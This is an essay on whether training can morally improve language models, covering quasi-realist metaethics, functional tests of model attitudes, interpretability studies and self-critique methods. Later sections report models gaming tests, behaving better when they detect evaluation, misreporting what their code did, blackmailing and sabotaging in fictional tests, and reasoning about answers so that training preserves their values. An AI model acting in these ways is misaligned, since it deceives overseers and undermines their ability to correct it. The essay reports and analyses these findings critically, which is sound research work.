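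I think Blackburn has answered Egan's argument, but not the best argument that can be made from the same ideas. Ridge agrees that Egan switches between the two principles and that the argument fails as Egan stated it. But quasi-realists have promised to explain what people have in mind when they say things that sound realist, such as "my judgment is stable, but it might be mistaken." Sebastian Köhler complained in 2015 that Blackburn never says what state of mind this sentence expresses. Distinguishing real improvements from recognised ones doesn't help much, because on the expressivist view, Anna expresses her own approval of a change when she calls it a real improvement.

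### Later attempts

Ridge's own solution relies on the difference between "would" and "could". As Gamester explains it, someone holding a pen can believe that it would fall if she let go, while allowing that it could fail to fall. In the same way, Anna can believe that her judgment would survive every improvement while allowing that it could fail to. The problem would remain only if she were certain that her judgment was stable, and Ridge thinks such certainty would be her fault, not expressivism's. Gamester replies that this explains the wrong thought. Anna can now think that her judgment is stable and that it could be mistaken, but she still can't think that it could be both stable and mistaken, any more than she can think that the pen could both fall and not fall.

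Bex-Priestley accepts that expressivists must believe that their own stable judgments are true, but argues that this does little harm. Since Anna doesn't know which of her judgments are stable, she can still doubt all of them. She gives up only the thought that some of her mistakes are beyond correction, and Bex-Priestley thinks she is better off without it.

Gamester thinks this is half right. If Ben is less informed and less imaginative than Anna, she has a reason to trust her outlook over his beyond the fact that it is hers. She has no such reason if his outlook seems to her as good as her own. Gamester proposes that when reasonable outlooks would still conflict on a question after any amount of improvement, that question has no determinate answer.

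In Lenman's example of Anna and Ben, Anna avoids smugness, a vice in people who argue with one another, if she is as ready to change her mind as she expects Ben to be. But humility need not extend to everything. Chamberlain, in *Moral realism, quasi‐realism and moral steadfastness*, argues that quasi-realism can explain why it is often rational to refuse to doubt an obvious moral claim, even when many people reject it.

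Beddor's proposal seems the most promising. He suggests that "I might be mistaken" expresses uncertainty, whether the subject is morality or the weather. Let W be the claim that eating meat is wrong, S the claim that a person's belief in W would survive idealisation, and Pr her degree of confidence. She doubts even her idealised judgment if

Pr(not-W | S) > 0.

Even supposing that her belief would survive, she can give some chance to its being false without contradicting herself. It is difficult to explain how an attitude can have a degree of confidence, since someone can be fairly sure that an act is very wrong, or very sure that it is slightly wrong. Beddor starts from the idea that to think an act wrong is partly to favour blaming people for it. The severity of the blame then reflects how wrong she thinks the act is, and how strongly she favours blaming reflects how sure she is.

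This problem concerns only what Anna can think about herself. Even if Egan is right, a quasi-realist can say that someone else's judgment is stable and wrong, as Anna can say of Ben's. A developer assessing a language model is in the same position, and can coherently believe that the model would stand by a verdict through every change it would endorse, and that the verdict is bad.

### Approving a change before and after it happens

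A person may see a change as an improvement beforehand or only afterwards. Blackburn illustrates the difference with a visitor to a gallery. Suppose the visitor thinks abstract painting is a fraud and goes only to keep his daughter company. That morning he would have said that coming to like such pictures would be a lapse of taste. By the afternoon he likes several of them and thinks he has learned to look properly. If he is right, a rule that allowed only changes he approved of beforehand would have prevented an improvement.

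The later view can be wrong too, even though the later person has experienced both. Blackburn also describes a spiral of decline in which every step feels like progress. A new prison officer, for example, stops apologising to prisoners when he is late to unlock them. A few months later he stops learning their names, and after a year he ignores most of their complaints. At each stage he thinks his earlier self was soft and looks forward to being tougher still. He has become a worse man, although he approved of every step both before and after taking it.

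Ridge distinguishes three standards for judging a series of changes like this:

- the standards the person holds now, before any of the changes;
- the standards the person holds at the time of each change;
- the standards the person holds at the end.

He thinks Egan's notion of stability should use the standards held at each stage, because a believer has no rational way to abandon a belief that is stable in this sense. Gamester's definition of an accessible outlook also judges each step by the standards held at the time. But the officer's decline fits that definition too. Gamester writes "improvement*" with an asterisk as a reminder that the person takes the steps to be improvements, though they may not be.

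### A training loop

Suppose a model answers each moral question twice, picks the answer it judges better, and is fine-tuned on its choices. The developer repeats this for ten rounds. At the start, when a user complains that his brother has put their mother in a care home, the model asks what the brother's reasons were. In each round, it slightly prefers the firmer of its two answers. By the tenth round, it calls the brother selfish without asking about his reasons.

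Let a be the model before one of these rounds, b the model after it, and j the outlook of a person judging them. It may be true that

b >_a a and b >_b a,

so that b is better than a by the standards of both versions. It does not follow that b >_j a. The earlier model's consent counts for little if its own taste for firm answers is what the training amplifies. The later model's satisfaction counts for even less, because the same training that changed its answers also changed the standards it uses to assess them. A developer who wanted a satisfied model could train for satisfaction directly.

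Asking the original model to assess the final one is more useful, since the original might object to the whole change after accepting every step. But it might also object to a real improvement, like the man on the morning of his gallery visit. A model that has learned from human writing to disregard the suffering of fish might call a later version sentimental for taking it seriously. If the developer stops whenever the original model objects, training will preserve that model's faults. Continuing as long as the latest version approves can make the model steadily worse. Somebody therefore has to look at what changed and judge which version is right.

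The result may also depend on the steps taken to reach it. Gamester considers a person who could improve by her own standards until she permanently accepted a moral claim, or take different steps, equally acceptable to her, and end up permanently rejecting it. He says she might as well flip a coin about that claim. A developer can look for something similar by running the same training several times with the examples in different orders. If the final models disagree about euthanasia, the procedure hasn't settled the question. If they agree, the order of the examples probably isn't deciding the answer, but every final model may have inherited the same mistake from the starting model.

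### Judging a procedure from within

An optimist can accept nearly all of this. Developers never had a standpoint outside their own values, so they lose nothing by admitting that they cannot judge a model from one. Someone who complains that the tenth version is too harsh about the brother also relies on a conviction that one should hear a person's reasons before blaming him. Nobody can certify that conviction from outside morality, but it is still a good reason to change the training. Dworkin responds similarly to sceptics who demand an explanation of how people detect moral truth. He would sooner believe that people have a special, fallible capacity for moral judgment than that there is no moral objection to torturing a child for fun.

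The sceptic is therefore right that no score or procedure makes a model morally better by definition. But the optimist claimed only that a procedure can cause moral improvement, and that claim still holds, provided that somebody judges whether the model has improved.

In practice, a developer could audit the results by giving the original and final models the same unfamiliar cases and asking people to compare the answers, without knowing which model wrote which, and explain their preferences. The judges should include people who have had to put a parent in a care home. They might notice that one answer ignores the mother's dementia, or assumes that the brother had money for a nurse. They might also find that an answer they disliked at first was more perceptive than their own, and revise their standards. This is ordinary moral criticism, and it can go wrong, for instance when all the judges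 share a prejudice.

Another weakness of language model audits is that judges who ask a model for advice every day may gradually adopt its way of judging. Their approval then becomes more like the later model rating itself favorably. A developer can guard against this by including judges who seldom use the model and by recording people's views on the test cases before training begins.

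## The case that a language model has no sensibility to improve

An audit of this kind compares samples of text. If judges prefer the final model's answers about the brother and the care home, they will expect it to do better with other families too, which makes sense only if the answers come from a lasting disposition. Other sceptics deny that the model has one. They think it has no moral attitudes and only writes the kind of sentences that people with moral attitudes write. Training could still improve the sentences, as an editor improves a speech, but the model would have no sensibility that could get better or worse.

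### Voicing an attitude and having one

Rosa feels sick when she sees a neighbour kick his dog. She crosses the road to stop him, and a month later it still bothers her. Her disapproval involves feeling, moves her to act and persists. Expressivists rely heavily on the link to action, since one of their main reasons for identifying moral judgments with attitudes is that a sincere moral judgment usually gives a person some motivation to act on it.

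Suppose one user asks a model for a passionate attack on fox hunting, and a minute later another asks for an equally passionate defence. The model writes both, does nothing further about foxes, and carries nothing over from one conversation to the other. Anyone who took the passages at face value would have to credit the model with whichever attitude the latest user had requested. In terms of Blackburn's input-output picture, the sceptic objects that a language model has the input but lacks the output, because it produces only a set of probabilities for the next piece of text.

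The fox-hunting example is weaker than it looks, because barristers and debaters can also argue either side of a case, and they have moral views of their own. It is more telling that models asked for their own verdict sometimes reverse it depending on how the user words the question or seems to feel about it. A sceptic can say that this is what to expect from a system with no moral view of its own.

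### Dogkas's mechanical expressivism

Dogkas makes a philosophical version of the objection in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, a paper for an August 2026 workshop. He begins with moral realism, which he says requires a competent judge to be causally connected to the moral facts. He argues that language models fail this condition because they manipulate symbols without understanding them. He relies on John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man in a room follows rules for answering Chinese messages and produces good replies without knowing any Chinese.

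Since models cannot track moral facts, Dogkas proposes an expressivist account of their moral language. But he thinks the attitudes they express belong to other people. When a model calls a policy unjust, it expresses a compressed average of the attitudes in its training data, and it has no feelings or commitments of its own. He calls this "mechanical expressivism" and thinks it does harm. On his account, learning from human feedback penalises unusual answers, so training treats the moral ideas of minorities as noise, and people who think their problems through with a model drift towards the majority's concepts without noticing.

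The argument against realism adds little to this case, because quasi-realists don't think that human moral judgments track independent facts either. The case depends mainly on the claim that the model has no attitudes of its own. If models are like condolence cards, which express sympathy without feeling it, their moral sentences get their meaning from attitudes that only people have.

Dogkas supports the comparison mainly by describing how models work, which is the weakest part of his argument. At the level he thinks fundamental, a model only combines symbols according to their statistics. But someone who described Rosa's brain only as ions crossing membranes would not find disapproval of cruelty there either. To show that a model has no attitudes, Dogkas would have to show that nothing in its larger-scale organisation functions as attitudes do in people, and he reports no experiments.

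His claim about averages is also doubtful as stated. A base model can continue a sermon in the voice of a Quaker and a ship's log in the voice of a slave trader, and neither voice is an average. The claim fits fine-tuned assistants better, although developers shape those according to documents written by a small number of people, which is different from reproducing the most common opinion. His worry about minority views doesn't depend on the rest of his argument, since even a school textbook, which has no attitudes, can narrow its readers' moral vocabulary.

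### What a functional test would ask

The usual reply to objections like this one is functionalism, which holds that a state is an attitude because of what it does. Similarly, something counts as a lock because it keeps a door shut, whether it is made of brass or software. McDowell defines a sensibility as a propensity to form attitudes, which requires neither biology nor sensation on its face, though it leaves open what an attitude is. Even Hume, who based morality on feeling, allowed for "calm passions" that people know more by their effects than by how they feel. If a sensibility is a disposition to respond to situations in particular ways, then a model has one to the extent that its responses are stable, influence its actions and are sensitive to reasons.

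Stability can be put more exactly. Let R(c, k) be the model's response to a moral case c in a context k, where the context includes the wording of the question, the order of the options and everything earlier in the conversation. Stability requires that

R(c, k) ≈ R(c, k′)

whenever k and k′ differ only in ways that make no moral difference. A researcher can test this by putting the same case in many contexts. Somebody has to decide which differences matter morally, so even this test relies on moral judgment. A user's name shouldn't affect whether it was wrong to read her diary, but her age might.

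Influence on action requires that what a model approves of in conversation also shapes what it does when it can act, as many models now can by sending emails, editing files and running programs. If a model condemns reading other people's private messages, but then opens a colleague's personal mail while looking for a free meeting slot, its condemnation did not influence its action. A match between a model's answers to questions and its behaviour in tasks that raise the same issue would be evidence of influence. An experiment that changes something inside the model and finds that both change together would be better evidence, since answers and behaviour might otherwise match by coincidence.

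A spam filter could pass both of these tests, because it sorts similar messages similarly and acts on the result. But it can't reconsider a message in capital letters when someone explains that a frightened grandmother wrote it. To be sensitive to reasons, a model must change its response when a morally relevant fact changes, but not when someone merely pushes. If it condemns a doctor for hiding a prognosis, it should reconsider on learning that the patient had asked not to be told, but not because the user has repeated "are you sure?" four times. Researchers can measure the effects of new facts and of pressure side by side, and should include reasons the model is unlikely to have met in training.

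People pass these tests imperfectly, so a model's result will be a matter of degree. Some sceptics will say that a system could pass all of them and still have no attitudes, because it feels nothing. Whether it feels anything may matter a great deal to what people owe it, and perhaps to whether it can sympathise with anyone. It matters less to a developer who wants to know whether good answers today predict good conduct next month, because that depends on stability, influence and sensitivity to reasons.

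### Thirty-nine models and five questions

Economists have a way of checking whether a person's choices fit together. Suppose a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money, and on another day buys pears although apples are cheaper. No single ranking of apples and pears explains both purchases. Write x R y if a person chose x when y was also on offer. The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids any chain

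x₁ R x₂ R … R xₙ

in which other choices reveal a strict preference for xₙ over x₁. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a shopper's choices obey this axiom exactly when someone maximising a fixed utility function could have made them.

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to 39 models, many of them from 2024. The models rated five practices from 0 to 5:

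- withholding the truth to spare someone's feelings;
- letting machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient;
- using personal data without consent for a large social benefit;
- risking harm to a few people to save many;
- restricting personal freedom for the general welfare.

In each of 161 rounds, a model had to choose one of 100 sets of five ratings. A constraint that changed each round determined which sets were available. In one round, for instance, a model might have to approve less of white lies in order to approve more of using personal data. Seror did not require perfect consistency, because the 100 options might leave out the set a model would otherwise have chosen. He compared each model's score with the scores of simulated choosers that picked at random from the same options.

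Of the 39 models, two were more consistent than 99% of the random choosers, five more beat 95% of them, and another two beat 90%. Every developer in the study had at least one model among the seven that passed at the 5% level. If all 39 had been choosing at random, we would expect about two to pass at that level, so seven suggests that luck doesn't explain all the passes. The other 32 models, including most of the large ones, were not clearly more consistent than chance. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so it is hard to read passing as a sign of moral sophistication.

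A model that always moved towards the middle of the scale, whatever the question, would also look consistent, and the seven models that passed had preferences near the middle. Seror estimated that their ideal answers ranged only from 2.2 to 3.06, on a scale whose midpoint is 2.5. GPT-4 departed slightly from this pattern and was more tolerant of white lies and of risking a few lives to save many. When asked directly, the models also expressed less approval of using personal data, restricting freedom and handing decisions to machines than their constrained choices implied. If a person did this, one might suspect them of giving the answer that sounded more respectable.

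Seror says that consistent answers may come from imitation. He also says he did not test whether the preferences affect action or whether small changes to the prompt would alter them. His result therefore covers only part of stability, and today's models are very different from the ones he studied.

### Moral concepts inside the model

Looking inside a model gives another kind of evidence. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined 14 models, made up of seven base models and the fine-tuned version of each. They used moral foundations theory, a view in psychology that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern they assembled about 200 short scenarios. As a model reads, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Yu and colleagues recorded these at the end of each scenario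 and computed

v = (average activation for care scenarios) − (average activation for the comparison scenarios),

and likewise for the other four concerns. Each v is a direction in the space of possible activations. If the model has something like a concept of care, texts about care should lie further along that direction than others do.

To check this on ordinary writing, Yu and colleagues used Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven base models, the directions for all five concerns separated the relevant posts from posts about social convention. The separation was sometimes slight. We know only that in every case a relevant post outscored a conventional one more than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each figure comes from whichever layer separated the posts best.

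They also changed a model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire. Adding a multiple of v raised its endorsement of the matching concern, and subtracting one lowered it. The effect grew roughly in proportion to the multiple used in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. Adding v for loyalty, authority or sanctity also moved answers about politics in a conservative direction, as psychologists would predict from human surveys.

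Yu and colleagues conclude that models are more than "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. They have a good case that a model's moral answers depend on organised concepts, but having a concept is not the same as having the attitude. An anthropologist may understand exactly what a village regards as sacred without regarding it as sacred herself. The concepts were already present in the base models, which will continue a text in anyone's voice, so these concepts look more like a novelist's knowledge of moral life than like one person's morals.

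Fine-tuning changed how models used the concepts, in ways that differed between developers. In the smaller Llama model, the direction for care became much more distinct, while in a Qwen model of similar size all five directions became less distinct. After fine-tuning, steering along these directions changed the Llama and Mistral models' questionnaire answers more than before, and the Qwen models' answers less. This fits poorly with the idea that every model reflects the same average of human opinion. However, Yu and colleagues measured the effects of steering only with questionnaires, so their results don't show whether it also changes how a model acts.

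### Emotion concepts and preferences

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied something closer to motivation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which characters felt one of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation, and used the model's activations to find a direction for each emotion. Activity along these directions depended on a text's meaning as well as its vocabulary. For example, when a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only the number in the message from a safe dose to a dangerous one changed the activity. This is a small piece of evidence that the model is sensitive to reasons, since the size of the dose is what ought to make a difference.

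The researchers then had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and ranked the activities with Elo scores, the system that chess federations use to rate players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583. Activities that activated the direction for "blissful" tended to rank high, with a correlation of 0.71, and activities that activated "hostile" tended to rank low, with a correlation of −0.74. When the researchers added the "blissful" direction while the model read about certain activities, those activities gained 212 points on average, and when they added "hostile" instead, the same activities lost 303.

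Elo scores produce a ranking even from circular choices, so they don't show consistency in Seror's sense, but they do show that the same internal states that represent emotions help determine what the model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these representations also affected how often the model blackmailed someone in a test scenario, flattered users, or exploited flaws in how a task was scored. This is much better evidence than a questionnaire for the claim that attitudes must influence action. Still, altering these representations artificially is a little like giving someone a drug. Alcohol can make a man pick a fight, which shows that something in him affects his temper but not that he has a settled attitude towards the person he hits.

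The researchers say that none of this implies that the model feels anything, and they call the states "functional emotions". Rosa's anger at her neighbour stays with her while she makes dinner, but the researchers found no persistent activity in the model that carried the assistant's own mood. The emotion directions reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the passage the model is processing. The model can recover the earlier mood by looking back over the conversation, rather as someone might by rereading her diary.

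### Whether talk matches conduct

If the attitudes a model expresses in conversation had no influence on its work, it would fail the test of action. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, thinks that current models are largely like this. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026), he writes that the part of a model that chats and apologises does not seem to be in charge of the part that writes code. He compares the part that chats to Friedrich von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who apparently wanted peace with the Soviet Union and learned of the invasion only hours beforehand. The ambassador's sincerity was therefore a poor guide to Germany's intentions.

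The analogy explains how a model could be sincere, in the functional sense, and still misleading. It is weak evidence, though, because Yudkowsky relies mostly on his own experience with the models of August 2026 and on one security incident. The emotion experiments count somewhat against him, since the same representations affected both what the model said it preferred and what it did. But two parts of a model could share representations and still not influence each other.

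Small tests from November 2026 give his suspicion some support. They concern Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took the dishonest shortcut 34% of the time in a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, where the rate went from 57% to 53%. In other tasks, Fable 5.2 claimed that its solutions used different numbers from those in its code.

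The comparison with and without the added line rests on a single task, and peralice calls all these findings, the work of a couple of days, very tentative. The comparison still illustrates a failure of stability that simple rewordings would miss, because whether anyone is measuring has little bearing on whether cheating is wrong. When drivers slow down for speed cameras, we conclude that they mind the fine more than the speeding, not that they have no attitudes. If Fable 5.2 is similar, then some of the honesty it shows in tests comes from a disposition to behave well when tested, and a developer who trained on those tests could strengthen that disposition while believing that the model was becoming more honest.

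Anthropic's own checks suggest that the problem extends beyond one task. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports on an automated audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, graders with access to the model's internal states judged that it had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not say whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Claude's constitution asks for consistent behaviour whether or not the model thinks it is being tested, which the functional test also requires.

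### Weights, character or conversation

Even if a model's dispositions passed every test, it would not be obvious what had those dispositions. This question rarely arises for people, because a person has one body and one memory, and their attitudes stay with them. With a language model, at least three different things could have the dispositions.

A single conversation is the easiest candidate to rule out as the thing that has a moral sensibility. A user may persuade a model to take the suffering of fish more seriously, and its later answers in that conversation may reflect this, but the model starts from its old view with the next user. A conversation can show a standing disposition, but it is too short-lived to have one.

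The weights last much longer, and they are what training changes. But the same weights can produce a nurse's reassurance, a murderer's monologue and both speeches about fox hunting. A sensibility that included all of these would be no more coherent than a library. Readers take a crime writer's ability to imagine a poisoner as a sign of her skill, not her morals.

That leaves the trained assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest thinking of the assistant as a character that the model is writing about, as an author writes about someone in a novel. Developers train this character to be honest and helpful, and the model fills in whatever they haven't specified from what it has learned about people. This accounts for the two speeches, because the assistant can write a villain's lines on request, just as an honest person can act in a play. Its own attitudes are the ones it shows when nobody has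 asked it to play a part.

The assistant's words can delete files and send money, so its character matters even if, like Hamlet, it is fictional and has no real attitudes. A stronger objection to improving the character is that the model may not stay in it. A long role-play or a clever prompt can bring out a different character, and if Yudkowsky is right, the character that chats is not the one that writes code. A developer would then have two sets of dispositions to improve, and training only on conversations might leave the model's conduct unchanged.

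The most defensible view is that a moral sensibility belongs to the assistant that a particular set of weights produces in ordinary use. The quality of that sensibility therefore depends partly on how reliably the weights produce the assistant's character. An assistant that stops being kind when someone tells it a certain sad story does not quite have the virtue it seems to have. So an audit has to sample many conversations and tasks, under different instructions, before anyone can say what the assistant is like.

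This answer makes the word "improve" slightly odd. A person who improves is still there afterwards and can remember how she used to be. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant gets a new set of weights and may keep the old set running for other customers, so it might be more accurate to say that a better assistant has replaced a worse one. That would matter if the old assistant had a claim to survive, but it matters little for comparing moral dispositions. A hospital's triage can likewise improve even if every nurse on the ward has changed.

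### Attitudes towards one's own attitudes

Quasi-realists also care about the capacity to have attitudes towards one's own attitudes. Someone who suspects that her contempt for beggars is a failure of imagination has this capacity, and without such attitudes she could not worry about being wrong. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its present actions might affect future models through training. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Fable 5.2 apparently did something similar when it chose an answer partly for the effect it expected training to have on its values.

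If such reasoning regularly changed what a model did, and favoured the same values in different settings, it would pass the functional test for a higher-order attitude. Occasional episodes fall well short of that. Training data also contains a great deal of speculation about AI systems that protect their goals from training, so a model that produces such reasoning may be continuing a familiar story.

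Guarding one's values is also different from questioning them. The woman in Blackburn's boat inspects her contempt for beggars because it might be a defect. A model that acts to keep training from changing its values is treating them as settled, which is closer to the smugness Blackburn warned against, even when the values are good. Højmark and Newman point out that GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers shared, but that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals just as well. This behavior would also spoil some of the evidence, because answers a model picks during training for their effect on its future self don't show how it would otherwise respond to the case.

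## What self-critique adds to a model's moral judgment

A developer can also train a model to question its answers, which is closer to what the woman in Blackburn's boat does when she examines her contempt for beggars. Whether self-critique improves the model's moral sensibility depends on whether the model notices something morally relevant that it had missed or only changes its wording. Similarly, someone who rereads an angry letter to her sister may remember that her sister has just lost her job, or may only remove the swear words.

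### The original method

Anthropic published the best-known version in December 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that would turn down harmful requests and explain why, and they wanted to train it without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that had learned only to be helpful, 16 short principles and about 183,000 prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. In one of their examples, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The method would handle it as follows:

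1. The model drafts an answer, which recommends an app for the purpose.
2. An instruction asks the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the draft. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises strongly against hacking and mentions the legal risk. The model goes through steps 2 and 3 four times, each time with a randomly chosen principle.
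4. The developers discard the first draft and the critiques, attach the revised answers to the user's question, and fine-tune a base model on a large number of such pairs.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two new answers. Suppose that one simply refuses, while the other also suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. A model compares them using a principle, such as one that favours what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say.
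6. The developers train a preference model on these comparisons, together with human judgments of helpfulness, and adjust the fine-tuned model's weights so that its answers score higher.

The finished model has learned to give the kind of answer that self-critique used to produce, without first criticising a draft, so training has changed how it tends to respond. People who compared answers judged it less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels of harm, and it seldom gave evasive answers.

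Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a rewritten answer without a critique first. The critique helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revised answers were generally less harmful than its drafts. So the model could improve an answer without correctly identifying what was wrong with it. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but that benefit is doubtful if the stated reasons are often wrong.

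Too much of this training led some models to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts, including one that asked whether white people were superior. Each reassurance may have scored well with the preference model, but a person who said this to everyone would not seem especially caring. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction appeared to help.

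### What had changed by 2026

Anthropic still has its models revise their own answers, but much else about the training has changed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company responded after Claude Opus 4 failed a blackmail scenario. The researchers measured how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in fictional tests. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate of this misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

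The most efficient training data was conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. To produce them, Claude wrote an answer, reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit that section. Training on these conversations reduced the rate to about 1%, compared with 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting.

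This is consistent with the earlier finding about critiques. Bai and colleagues compared rewriting after a written critique with rewriting immediately, whereas Kutasov and colleagues compared rewritten answers with first attempts. Rewriting can matter a great deal even if writing a critique first does not. The later result is also evidence that what a model says can influence what it does, because training it to advise other people changed how it behaved when it could act for itself. However, the tests covered only three kinds of misconduct, and Kutasov and colleagues accept that Claude might still act harmfully in situations they have not tried.

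Anthropic now also trains models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. In one experiment, training on a large collection of these texts cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The models had learned a good deal about the character in the documents but had not fully adopted it. They still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

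OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, described in December 2024, has reasoning models do this checking in ordinary use. It teaches them the text of written safety policies and trains them to work out how the policies apply before they answer.

### Reminders, facts and rules

When the model criticised its draft about the wifi, it brought up the neighbour's privacy. Nobody had told it anything about privacy since it wrote the draft, so the critique reminded it of something it already knew. In principle, a critique could also supply a fact the model lacked, or make the answer fit a rule regardless of what the model knew.

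Self-critique cannot supply missing facts about the world. Let F be such a fact, x everything in the prompt, θ the model's weights and C the critique. The model produces C from x and θ, apart from some random choices that have nothing to do with F, so

I(F; C | x, θ) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who already had the prompt and the weights could learn nothing more about F from the critique. Suppose the neighbour is 82, has forgotten her password and has asked the user to get her back online. If he leaves this out of his message, ten rounds of critique will not reveal it, although a good critique might lead to a follow-up question from the model.

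Self-critique can help despite the equation, because a model can contain a fact without using it in its verdict. A mathematical proof is similarly useful even though it only works out what the axioms already implied. People call a verdict ill-informed when it ignores relevant facts, even if the speaker knew them. A reminder can therefore make a verdict better informed without giving the model new information. This improvement belongs partly under information and partly under sensitivity on Blackburn's list.

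Some evidence suggests that models already have moral considerations that a critique could bring out. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tracked which ethical framework six models relied on at each step of reasoning through moral problems. More than half the time, a model changed framework from one step to the next. Simple classifiers could partly predict the framework in use from the activations in certain layers. But the models were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion when their reasoning was unstable, so raising more considerations doesn't ensure that a model weighs them well.

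Fitting an answer to a rule need not involve any information. For example, a receptionist who never gives out test results by telephone may not know why the clinic forbids it. But some rules do contain knowledge. The rule against suddenly stopping long-term steroids is based on what happened to patients who did, and people who follow it benefit from those patients' experience without having heard of them. A principle that a model should be less harmful contains much less knowledge, because the model has to work out for itself what the harm is.

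### Retrieval and testimony

Retrieval and human testimony can supply facts that self-critique cannot. If the user asks whether he may connect to his neighbour's unsecured network, retrieval can find the current law where he lives. But retrieval works best for facts that somebody has written down, and probably no document mentions that the neighbour forgot to set a password. The model would have to learn that from the user or the neighbour.

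The retrieved law may be out of date, and a user who wants free wifi may invent an elderly neighbour to get it. A model with more facts in its prompt still has to judge which ones to trust. Self-critique may help by prompting it to look for signs that the user's story is false.

Testimony can also improve the principles themselves. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks for the message in English. A longer one explains that the two words are unfamiliar and asks what they mean. A person preferred the longer reply because the shorter one seemed a little snarky and its request for English dismissive. A program given only that choice, without the person's reasons, might infer a principle in favour of detail.

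Bell and colleagues built a constitution from reasons like these, together with people's general statements about how AI should behave. Participants preferred it to one inferred from choices alone, and considered it more coherent and more morally grounded. The reasons are better information in Blackburn's sense, since they concern how people experience what a model says to them. They may still be bad reasons, and someone still has to decide how much it matters that a reply sounds snarky.

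### Whether self-correction changes more than wording

In moral self-correction, a model revises an answer after a general instruction, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (July 2024) proposes that this ability is superficial. It argues that if a model had really corrected itself, traces of bias or toxicity should shrink in its activations as well as in its text. It reports signs that the traces in the activations do not shrink as they should, and that models sometimes overlook toxic phrases or add acceptable text to the end of an answer. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) also examines feedback from outside the model, and concludes that self-correction is not an innate capability.

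The training examples may be part of the problem. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that self-correction relies on shortcuts in how those examples are worded. Models could tell that something in their output was immoral, but struggled to identify the cause. This would help explain how the models in the original Anthropic experiment could improve their answers despite writing bad critiques.

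Another experiment did find changes inside a model. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked a small model called Zephyr-7B to make a text less toxic. Meanwhile, they tracked its activations along a direction that separates toxic comments from harmless ones. They describe the process with the equation

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, x) p(c | x),

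where x is the conversation so far, y is the answer, and the sum runs over two values of c, a moral concept and an immoral one. A moral instruction makes the moral concept more active, which raises the chance of a less toxic answer. After several rounds, the concept and the answers settle down.

The moral instruction changed more than the model's wording, but its effect was easy to reverse. When Liu and colleagues inserted an immoral instruction, the model's activations immediately became more toxic, even after several rounds of moral instructions. We would not consider a person very kind if he stopped being kind whenever someone told him to be cruel. The experiment also changed only the prompt, so any improvement was temporary.

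More recent models are trained with rewards for long reasoning, but reasoning before answering rarely changed their moral verdicts in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compared five leading model families with and without it. Reasoning reversed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, and in 9% for Qwen3.5, the model it affected most. In all five families, the ethical framework that the model named as its own changed more often than its verdict.

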